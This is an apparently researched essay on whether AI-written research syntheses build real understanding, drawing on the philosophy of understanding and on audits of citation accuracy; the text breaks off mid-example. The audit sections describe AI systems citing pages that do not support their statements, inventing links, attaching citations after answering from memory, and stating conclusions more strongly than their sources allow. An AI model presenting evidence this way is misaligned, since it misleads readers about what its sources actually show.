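# Do language model syntheses deepen understanding or only sound authoritative?

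## What a synthesis is and what it means to understand a subject

A synthesis is a text that draws conclusions from several sources together. A summary condenses one source, whereas the writer of a synthesis has to decide what the sources jointly support, even though some may disagree. Encyclopedia entries, journal review articles and briefing papers for ministers are syntheses, and people rely on them because nobody has time to read everything. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, describe a synthesis as something "a reader can consult in place of the field itself".

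Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write syntheses on request. The most thorough systems, called deep research agents, search in many steps and then write a long report with citations. These reports invite trust because they read well and name a source for most of their content. Whether they deserve it depends both on how the text relates to its evidence and on what readers can do with the subject afterward, which are easy to confuse.

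### How a system makes a synthesis

Suppose someone asks whether a later start to the school day raises pupils' marks. (The question is a real one, but the schools and studies in this example are imaginary.)

The system first turns the question into search queries. An agent may do this many times. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes systems that split a goal into subtasks, search, inspect the results and change their plan, often with separate components for planning, literature search and criticism. The wording of the queries strongly affects which sources the system finds. A search for "later school start improves grades" favours pages that report an improvement. It may miss a study that uses the terms "bell times" and "attainment", or one written in Finnish.

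A search engine then returns a ranked list, and the system takes the top results. Each comes with a snippet, a few lines of text from the page. The system can work from the snippets alone or open some of the pages in full, but agents seldom open every page they cite. Snippets tend to include a study's main result but may leave out limitations, such as the fact that only volunteers took part. Opening the page helps, but the system may still not see the full text. A paywall may limit it to the abstract, and software often splits a long document into passages and keeps only those that best match the query.

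Next, the model takes the question, the instructions and the collected passages as one long input and drafts the report a piece at a time. In a long job, an earlier step may have condensed the passages into notes, and qualifications are the first thing lost in condensing. A sentence in the draft may come from a retrieved page, from the text the model was trained on, or from a mixture of the two, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

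The last part of a synthesis is its citations. In some systems, the model cites a source as it writes each sentence. Others draft first and then search for a page to match each finished sentence. The weakness of drafting first is that a search for support tends to find support, and the finished sentence has no place for a study that contradicts it.

Evidence can drop out at every step, and some losses are much harder to notice than others. A reader can catch a bad citation by opening the page, but can't tell from the report alone that the search missed a study, or that a study ranked ninth when the system kept only the top eight. This is one reason experts who write systematic reviews, which search for all relevant studies by a stated method and rate their quality, publish their search terms and the number of studies they excluded. Some agents show a log of their queries, which helps readers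 spot losses in the first steps but is little help with the later ones.

Qadri and colleagues think there is a more fundamental problem than lost pages. A library catalogue or a search engine points to sources, each with an author and an address, and leaves the reader to weigh them, whereas a language model produces an answer. They argue that retrieval reduces this difference but does not remove it, because the model still transforms the retrieved pages into a fluent answer. A claim from a peer-reviewed paper and one from a chat forum can appear in the same style. Readers do not see which views were marginal and which were dominant, so the answer can suggest an agreement that nobody reached.

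This argument is based on how the systems work, without measurements, and part of it seems too strong. A report that links each sentence to the right passage does let readers find the source, much as a footnote does, and human reviewers paraphrase their sources too. But the point about surface still holds, because readers see the paraphrase first and may not go on to the source, and the paraphrase lacks most of the signs people normally use to judge who is speaking and how far to believe them.

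### What understanding adds to true belief

Most philosophers who work on understanding would say that a reader can believe every sentence of an entirely true report and still not understand its subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little.

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig separates three uses of the word "understand". A person can understand that a meeting starts at two, which is close to simply knowing it, or understand why a house burned down. A person can also understand a whole subject, such as politics or the American Civil War, which philosophers call objectual understanding. People who ask for a long report usually want to understand a whole subject, or to understand why something is so as a step toward that.

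Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), says understanding means grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". A reader might learn that marks rose at one school, that teenagers fall asleep late, and that the same school hired new teachers that year. The reader begins to understand these facts on seeing that extra sleep could explain the rise, that the new teachers could also explain it, and that the facts so far do not show which explanation is right.

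Kvanvig also holds that the picture must be accurate, but he cares less than most about how a person came by it. In one of his examples, someone reads a history of the Comanche full of errors, and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig would allow that this person understands the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others object that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method and cannot rest on such a fluke. The disagreement applies to cited reports because a model may give a correct account of a subject and attach citations that do not support it. Kvanvig's view implies that a reader who grasps that account understands the subject, while on Pritchard's view it depends on whether the process behind the account was reliable.

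In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), Catherine Elgin argues that an account of understanding which demands truth throughout cannot make sense of science's reliance on models and idealisations that are, strictly speaking, false. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes is wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but the child understands more about evolution than someone who denies it. Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves in a circle was also false, but it improved on earlier accounts. Elgin reaches the same conclusion in the abstract of *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), that understanding a subject cannot consist only of true beliefs.

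In reply, Pritchard accepts most of what Elgin's examples show. A physicist can use the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist, without believing it is literally true, and one who did believe it would have a defective understanding of gases. This gives a workable rule for judging a synthesis, which is that it may simplify as long as readers can tell it is simplifying. Smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited sources together warrant, breaks this rule because nothing in the sentence marks it as simplified.

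Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld judge whether a person has grasped the connections by what that person can do. Mechanics who understand engines, for example, can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how a change in one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm compares this state of mind to a map of causes whose values can vary, which a person can use to work out what would happen if those values changed.

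Alison Hills gives the most usable version, which she calls "cognitive control". Someone may accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. A person who understands can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason. They can also do this when the case changes somewhat, for example by working out whether the reason still holds if the recipients are merely less well off than the giver.

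The altered case is the most important item in this list, because a person can memorise an explanation and even reword it. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) give an example involving Isaac Newton in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In the 1690s someone asked Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation was wrong, and anyone who applied it to slight variants of the problem would have got them wrong.

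Some philosophers doubt that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge requires abilities too, since someone who knows that a light is red must be able to notice when it changes. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". The dispute matters little for testing readers, because neither philosopher denies that people who understand a subject can do certain things.

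Seeing how a set of claims fit together into a coherent picture feels like understanding, whether or not the claims are true. Wayne Riggs calls this state intelligibility, and Grimm calls it subjective understanding. A well-organised report is very good at producing it, and can do so just as well when the picture is wrong.

### Whether a text can pass understanding on

Even when the writer of a synthesis, human or otherwise, gets the connections right and sets them out clearly, the reader may not grasp them. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony, or learning something by being told it. If a friend tells you that the next train leaves at 4:15, you can come to know it too. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding is not passed on in the same way. A teacher can explain diabetes perfectly with no guarantee that the students will understand it as the teacher does. Linda Zagzebski's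 reason is that each person has to grasp the subject first hand. Hills's is that understanding is an ability, and telling people things rarely gives them an ability.

Grimm argues, on the other side, that one person can pass understanding to another as directly as they can pass on a train time. When someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener at once understands why they are late. Kenneth Boyd adds that the "first hand" argument would also rule out passing on knowledge, since nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, yet people pass on knowledge all the time. Xingming Hu takes the middle position that being told a cause brings at least a low degree of understanding.

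The two sides' examples may conflict less than their slogans do. "Traffic" works because the listener already knows about roads, cars and rush hours, so the one word fills in what was missing. Boyd likewise says that understanding passes when the recipient has the right conceptual scaffolding. In Pritchard's example, someone without that scaffolding learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. They know the cause, but will want to keep asking until they see how it produces the tides. If that is right, the same report could give understanding to a specialist and a list of facts to a newcomer, so any question about what a synthesis does for "the reader" should specify which reader. Experiments on learning can partly check this.

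### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

Readers' own reports that they understood don't settle whether a synthesis deepened their understanding. The philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted such reports in the 1960s because a bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it. De Regt later stated explicitly that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. Psychologists have since measured how much the two can differ. This report uses "perceived understanding" to mean how well a person believes they understand something, as opposed to how well a test shows they do.

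The best-known measurement comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. They rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Rozenblit and Keil named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

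People are usually thought to discover the gaps in their knowledge when they try to fill them, but this may not fully explain why their self-ratings fall. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies (studies whose plan the researchers fixed in advance) in which people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Failing to explain a zipper exposes no particular gap about snow, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. A falling self-rating is therefore a rough measure. It shows that people had overestimated themselves, but finding out what they know about a subject requires a test with right and wrong answers.

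One can also take the idea of illusion too far. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil list nine forms of it and argue that scientists, too, usually understand less than they believe. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that all explanations are incomplete, and so questions whether scientists in general suffer from illusions. Heck argues that scientists who treat every explanation as provisional can keep its limits in view. That seems right, and it implies that the fault lies in misjudging how much one understands, since partial understanding is normal and often useful. Two of the nine forms closely fit the reader of a synthesis. The explainer may wrongly think that the recipient has understood, and the recipient may wrongly think that the explainer understands the matter well and has explained it correctly and completely.

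### Three illusions to expect from AI

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) apply this research to AI. They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four visions. The one that concerns syntheses is "AI as Oracle", a tool that searches, evaluates and summarises a literature too large for any person to read. Its advocates expect it to be more exhaustive than a human reviewer and less inclined to pick studies that suit a favourite hypothesis. Messeri and Crockett take these benefits seriously, but they expect three illusions to follow when scientists begin to trust the tool as they would a knowledgeable colleague.

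The first is Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth, for which Messeri and Crockett cite experiments. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew. They add that people like simple, broad explanations, which an Oracle is meant to provide for a whole literature.

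A research community under the illusion of exploratory breadth believes it is exploring every testable hypothesis, when it is exploring only the narrower set that AI tools are good at testing. Readers of syntheses face a similar illusion, though Messeri and Crockett do not put it in these terms. Someone who has read a long report with sixty citations may feel that they have seen the field, when they have seen only what a handful of queries returned.

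The third illusion, of objectivity, is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent all standpoints. A standpoint is a position in society or in a discipline that affects which questions a person asks and which answers they accept. Messeri and Crockett argue that the tools reflect the standpoints of their developers and those found in their training data. They compare this illusion to an older one, in which scientists, then a fairly uniform group, mistook their shared outlook for an unbiased "view from nowhere".

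Readers of a signed review can ask who wrote it, where the author trained and which side they took in the last dispute. A model's report has no signature, seldom uses "I", and may describe a settled result in the same tone as one that half the field rejects. Readers can easily assume that a report without an author has no standpoint. Messeri and Crockett note that perceived objectivity is an important marker of credibility, so the impersonal tone that hides the choices behind a report also makes readers more willing to accept them. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, relay a related argument about algorithmic advice: users who cannot observe its quality rely on cues such as fluent language and a confident tone. Academics have long written in the same impersonal style, with much the same effect.

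Experiments support the first of the three illusions, but the other two were forecasts when Messeri and Crockett published them. Models have improved enormously since, but that alone does not answer the argument, because it never depended on the tools making mistakes. Messeri and Crockett say outright that more sophisticated models will not cure the illusions. That may be too pessimistic about the third, at least for syntheses. A report that names the camps in a dispute and lists what its search left out gives readers some of what they need to recognize a standpoint, though whether they use it needs to be tested by experiment.

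### Three questions to keep apart

We need different kinds of checks to tell whether the sources support a synthesis, whether it weighs the evidence correctly, and whether its readers come to understand the subject.

Support, or grounding, is the degree to which a text's cited sources back up its statements. Readers can check it by opening the cited pages. The usual measure is citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is attached to. Weighing is harder to check because readers have to know the evidence the text omits as well as the evidence it cites, and judge which studies deserve more trust. The last question can be answered only by testing people, preferably with altered cases of the kind Hills describes.

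A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. The reply to the question about school hours might run like this, with a citation after each of the first two sentences:

> After Northfield School moved its first lesson from eight o'clock to nine, average marks rose over the following year. Marks also rose at Eastbrook School, which made the same change. At both schools, then, better results followed a later start.

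Suppose both cited pages report exactly these results, so the text passes any check of its citations. Suppose also that five larger studies compared whole districts and found no change in marks, except where pupils slept longer, and that the search missed these studies because they use the term "bell times". The text's claims are then supported by its sources, but it gives the two schools too much weight. Its reader concludes that later starts raise marks and can cite two schools as evidence. But if a head teacher asks what would happen at a school where the pupils simply went to bed an hour later, the reader cannot work out the answer.

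## Whether the cited sources support the statements

The imaginary text about Northfield and Eastbrook passes any check of its citations, but many real reports do not. How badly a report fails depends on the system that wrote it and on who checks it.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked whether the sources cited in search engines' written answers supported the statements. The sources fully supported roughly half of the sentences, according to the summary in *Cited but Unused* by Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026). Answers have since grown from a paragraph to well over a hundred sentences in some cases, and language models now do most of the checking.

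### How the check works

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, set out the check in its most complete form. They split an answer into statements, usually one per sentence, and set aside filler such as "That's a great question!" One table records which sources each statement cites. Another records which sources support it, including sources it doesn't cite. A text with four statements and three listed sources might look like this:

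| Statement | Sources it cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C |
| 2 | B | none |
| 3 | A, C | C |
| 4 | none | C |

Two of the four citations lead to a source that supports the statement (statement 1 to A and statement 3 to C), so the text's citation accuracy is 2/4.

Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting statement-source pairs that the text cites. The right-hand column contains five such pairs, and the text cites two of them, so its citation thoroughness is 2/5. The unsupported share is the fraction of statements that none of the listed sources support. Only statement 2 of the four lacks support, so this share is 1/4.

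In symbols, let C(i,j) be 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise, and let S(i,j) be 1 if source j supports statement i. Then:

- accuracy = Σ C(i,j)·S(i,j) / Σ C(i,j)
- thoroughness = Σ C(i,j)·S(i,j) / Σ S(i,j)

Accuracy and thoroughness have the same numerator, so a system can easily trade one for the other. If the text kept only the citation from statement 1 to A, its accuracy would rise to 100% and its thoroughness would fall to 1/5. But low thoroughness is often a mild fault. Statement 1 loses marks for citing only one of the three sources that support it, and few readers need all three. Statement 4 is more annoying, because support for it exists but the text doesn't cite it.

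Checking one source at a time suits summaries better than syntheses. For example, the statement "Marks rose at both schools after a later start" draws on two pages, and neither supports it alone. The DeepTRACE judge, a language model, is given one page and one statement. It can answer "partial", but the table records only yes or no. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by checking whether the sources cited in or next to a sentence support it together. This rule seems better because the purpose of a synthesis is to combine sources.

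DeepTRACE also scores source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that the full list supports. In the example, source C supports statements 1, 3 and 4, so C alone is enough and the score is 1/3. A low score may mean that the system padded its list, but agreement among independent studies can also lower the score, even though it strengthens the evidence.

A more basic problem is that the published method for computing source necessity can give wrong values. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues draw a dot for each statement and each source, join every supporting pair with a line, and look for a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of dots that touches every line. If two sources each support the same two statements, one source is enough, so necessity should be 1/2. But a minimum vertex cover of the four lines needs two dots, either both sources or both statements.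 Counting the sources in the cover gives 2/2 or 0/2, depending on which cover the program returns.

The definition requires the smallest set of sources that reaches every supported statement, known as a minimum set cover. The paper's worked example seems to be based on this set, so the program may differ from the paper's description of it. Until someone checks the program, the source necessity figures deserve little weight.

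### What the DeepTRACE audit found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public systems through their ordinary web pages and reported results as of 27 August 2025. ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, was the source of 168 questions, and experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed the other 135. The researchers count nine systems, although their tables have eleven columns because some products appear in several modes.

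Two scores apply only to the debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it includes at least one statement for the position in the question and at least one against it. A one-sided answer is also overconfident if its wording gets the top mark on a five-point confidence scale. All figures below are percentages.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Source necessity |
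|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Search* | | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6 | 19.4 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 24.4 | 69.0 |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 65.8 | 20.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 81.6 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 32.8 |
| *Deep research* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
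| You.com | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.2 |
| You.com ARI | 0.0 | not given | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 | 42.7 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 33.1 |

The label "deep research" predicts very little about whether a system's sources support its statements. GPT-5's agent had the fewest unsupported statements of any system, but most of the other agents did worse than ordinary search. Longer source lists didn't help either. You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources on average and left two thirds of them uncited, so the length of its list was a misleading sign of care.

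The agents used less confident language. Perplexity's answers to debate questions were overconfident 82% of the time in search mode and 6% in deep research mode. But most of the agents still gave only one side on most debate questions.

Some of that one-sidedness comes from the questions. For example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" asks for reasons on one side, so a system that gives only those is doing what the user asked. GPT-5's agent argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why to ban it, and against a ban when asked why not to. Such answers can mislead someone trying to learn about bottled water, though they are useful for preparing for a debate. The score is also lenient in one respect, because it counts an answer as two-sided if even one sentence gives the opposing view.

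Several of the figures should be treated with caution. The preprint by Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) lists Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text, and the conference version repeats both figures. The difference affects the verdict because the paper classes anything below 50% as problematic. In GPT-5's deep research column, thoroughness, source necessity and the share of relevant statements are all 87.5%, and the unsupported share is exactly the remaining 12.5%. Scores that measure such different things would rarely coincide like this.

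The figures in Perplexity's deep research column are also hard to reconcile with each other. An average answer had 30 statements and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, three or four of them supported their statements. But with 97.5% of statements unsupported, an average answer had less than one supported statement. Averaging across very different answers could explain part of the gap.

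The support checks also seem too few to cover every pairing of a statement with a source. The paper mentions about 80,000 in all, but GPT-5's agent alone averaged 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, or about 2,600 pairs. Over 303 questions, that makes nearly 800,000 pairs. Either the judge skipped most pairs or the 80,000 checks cover only part of the audit.

Two people labelled 100 statement–source pairs by hand, and the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62. If half the pairs were truly supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, that correlation would mean about 81% agreement. A system with perfect citations would then score only about 81%, which is close to what GPT-5's agent got. Real errors are unlikely to be so even, so this calculation is only an illustration and can't be used to correct the scores.

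The audit is still good evidence that public systems in mid-2025 often made statements their own sources did not support, and that some systems did this much more often than others. It is weak evidence about differences of only about ten points between two systems.

### Links that never existed

A citation can fail because the linked page is missing. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems that answered the same set of research questions. For each dead link, they checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had ever saved a copy. They called the link stale if it had, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and hallucinated if it had not.

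Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues describe the second range as a lower bound on the share of invented links. That looks doubtful, because their method also counts a real page as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never visited it. They give reasons to expect an undercount, such as leaving out sites that block automated visitors, but these don't clearly outweigh the overcount.

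The claim that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary search models depends on one agent's results. The two agents tested invented 10.7% of their links overall, compared with 4.8% for eight search models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than every search model except Anthropic's two. Most of its dead links were stale, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated index.

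The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a separate set of 168,021 links from three newer models, 5.4% of the links in answers about business were dead, compared with 11.4% in answers about theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest rate was 17.4%, in answers about health and medicine.

Dead links are the easiest fault in this section to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, then let three models use it to correct their own answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access, but opening a sample in a real browser suggested that most of those pages existed. The model also has to be capable enough to act on the results. GPT-5 Nano, a much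 smaller model, ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged as dead.

### Working links without the facts

A repaired link shows only that a page exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a reader might assume go together: the link works, the page is about the same topic as the statement, and the page supports the specific facts. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and used language models to judge whether the cited pages matched the statements' topics and supported their facts.

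For each of the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. The share of facts that the cited pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report at all.

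This pattern makes unsupported statements hard for readers to catch, because the citations pass a quick check. Someone who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject will probably be reassured, and will notice the problem only by searching the page for the specific number or date.

Onweller and colleagues' strictest score, which they call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports a statement. A true statement fails if the page doesn't mention it or if the judge is uncertain. The method of matching citations to sentences is also strict. A citation at the end of a passage applies to every preceding sentence that lacks its own, a rule under which many human writers would do badly. If a writer correctly cites a source for one fact after two sentences of background that the source doesn't mention, both background sentences fail.

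They then varied how many tool calls (uses of an outside tool, such as a search) an agent could make, from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. The scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more pages to draw on mixes up which page each fact came from. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. For example, more searching may also lead to longer reports, with more specific claims and more uncited sentences for each citation to cover. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and the two models differed so much that there may be no general rule for how steep the drop is.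 Even so, the result is a serious reason to doubt that an agent's answer gets more reliable the longer it searches.

In SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether cited sources supported the statements in models' medical answers. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve pages before writing. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of support, an answer with 20 statements would be fully supported only about 36% of the time. Most of a system's statements can therefore be supported even when few of its answers are fully supported. The share of fully supported answers is a more useful measure for patients than the share of supported statements, because a patient might act on a single wrong dose.

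Percentages from different audits can't be compared directly. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on identical answers and got unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18%. They also warn that checking only the beginning of a source inflates the rate severalfold. Onweller and colleagues gave their topic judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If their fact judge worked from the same shortened text, some of the failures it recorded are checking errors.

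### Where the citations hold up

Some systems do much better. Patel and colleagues asked systems to write the related-work sections of 63 recent computer science papers, giving them only each paper's abstract and access to one archive of papers. They counted a citation as good if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence citing it, and a sentence as covered if the sources cited in it, or in the sentences on either side, supported all of its claims.

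For OpenAI's deep research agent, 40% of citations were good and 14% of sentences were covered. Patel and colleagues' pipeline, which filters out irrelevant papers and ranks the rest before writing, reached 94% and 90% when it used Claude Opus 4 with GPT-4.1. A simple search agent with Claude Opus 4 reached 70% and 76%. The comparison is imperfect because the pipeline also used a second model, but it suggests that much of the problem lies in how a system handles its sources before drafting. If so, developers can fix a good part of it without better models.

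Human-written sections don't score 100% either. Patel and colleagues checked a small sample of the original related-work sections by hand and estimated that 90% of citations were good and 85% of sentences were covered. The best pipelines score at about that level, though their scores come from an automatic check of many sections. The human estimates are still a more sensible target than 100%.

Better citations did not mean more complete coverage. OpenAI's agent, which had weak citations, included 39% of the essential facts in the human-written sections, while the two versions of the pipeline with the best citations included 31% and 33%.

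### Citations added after the fact

Even when a cited page supports a statement, the model may have taken the statement from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that document to produce it. For example, a model can state a fact from its training data and then cite a page that supports it.

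van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the origin of citations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, in two versions. One came with a sentence containing the answer and the other with an irrelevant sentence of the same shape. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end its sentence.

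The model's decision to cite depended heavily on a match between names. Early in its processing, the model in effect marked "Uganda" as a word in both the document and the question, and that mark influenced its later decision to cite. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that a citation can come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

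The best support for this is that van Dort and Heuss could adjust citing almost independently of the answers. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening such parts removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. But these results come from one small model answering one-fact questions from one-sentence documents. On questions that need several documents, the same adjustment raised the rate of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The experiment provides little evidence about how a large agent cites after reading forty pages.

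Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations without access to its internals. They had Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answer a question from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary.

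Citations moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three agents trained further from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The test shows that matching words can be enough to attract a citation, even when the model can also see a better source. Khan and Bhuyan slightly overstate the result when they read it as proof that about one citation in seven is unfaithful. The altered passage now contains part of the answer, so there is some reason to cite it, and a citation that moved may still have been faithful before the change.

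Abbas and colleagues tried to measure how often models answer from memory instead of from the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact in every passage, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If a model gave the original fact instead of the false one, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation. The share of answers from memory depends on how far the false date is from the original. For one model, it was 5% when the date was a few years off and 16% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good behavior, so these figures are a rough estimate of how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the passages.

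They also found that standard software for checking support could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. They explain this by saying that a model working from memory picks a page that agrees with that memory. This explanation fits ordinary use, where the page and the memory usually agree and no check of support could separate the answers. But it doesn't fit their experiment, where the cited page gave a different date and the software missed the contradiction.

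When the cited page supports a single fact, readers have their evidence, and it seems to make no difference to them how the model came up with the sentence. Historians also remember things first and look up the reference afterward.

Where a statement comes from matters more when the evidence is mixed or has changed. A system that writes from memory and then looks for sources that agree can repeat what most people believed when its training ended and cite an old page for it. Systems that cite as they write can also fail, as the experiments above show, since they all used models of this kind. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares that approach with adding citations afterward. Onweller and colleagues summarise its result as a trade-off between coverage and correctness, so neither method is better on both.

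### What a perfect score would leave unknown

The easiest way to get a perfect score is to copy. An answer made of twenty sentences from twenty web pages, each followed by the right link, has 100% citation accuracy and no unsupported statements. If no two pages overlap, its thoroughness is also 100%. But it contains only quotations, with no conclusions drawn from them.

A report can also get a perfect score when its sources are wrong, for example by repeating and citing a page's false claim that a drug is safe for children. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they did not test whether answers were correct. Goo and colleagues ran their preferred checker on questions about the conclusions of medical studies and found almost no relation between its verdicts and the correct answers. They expected this, because the checker tests only whether a passage supports a claim.

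Neither table includes evidence that the search missed, such as the five large studies of school starting times. The check also doesn't compare one source with another. A blog post and a trial with ten thousand patients each fill one column, and a "yes" in either column counts the same.

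## Whether conclusions are stronger than the evidence

The imaginary report on school hours cautiously concluded that better results followed a later start at two schools. Suppose it had instead concluded "Later starts raise marks", citing the same two pages, and that, according to Northfield's page, marks rose only among pupils who slept longer. A lenient citation check would pass this conclusion because both pages partly support it. But the report would have left out the condition about sleep, which appears on a page it cites.

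Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of that evidence supports at least part of it.
3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The second condition distinguishes smoothing from invention. The third explains why source-by-source checks such as DeepTRACE can miss smoothing. ConflictScore, a related measure that also checks for sources that contradict a claim, can still rate every source as supportive when the claim leaves out the conditions those sources state.

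### How SmoothScore works

Their measure, SmoothScore, uses language models to process a report in five steps. GPT-5-mini does the first four and GPT-5 does the last.

Singha Roy and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which of two ways of building models that handle both images and text looked more promising, and why. One way turns an image into a sequence of tokens, like the words of a sentence, and trains the model to predict the next one. The other is diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, answered that image tokens looked more promising than a design centred on Stable Diffusion.

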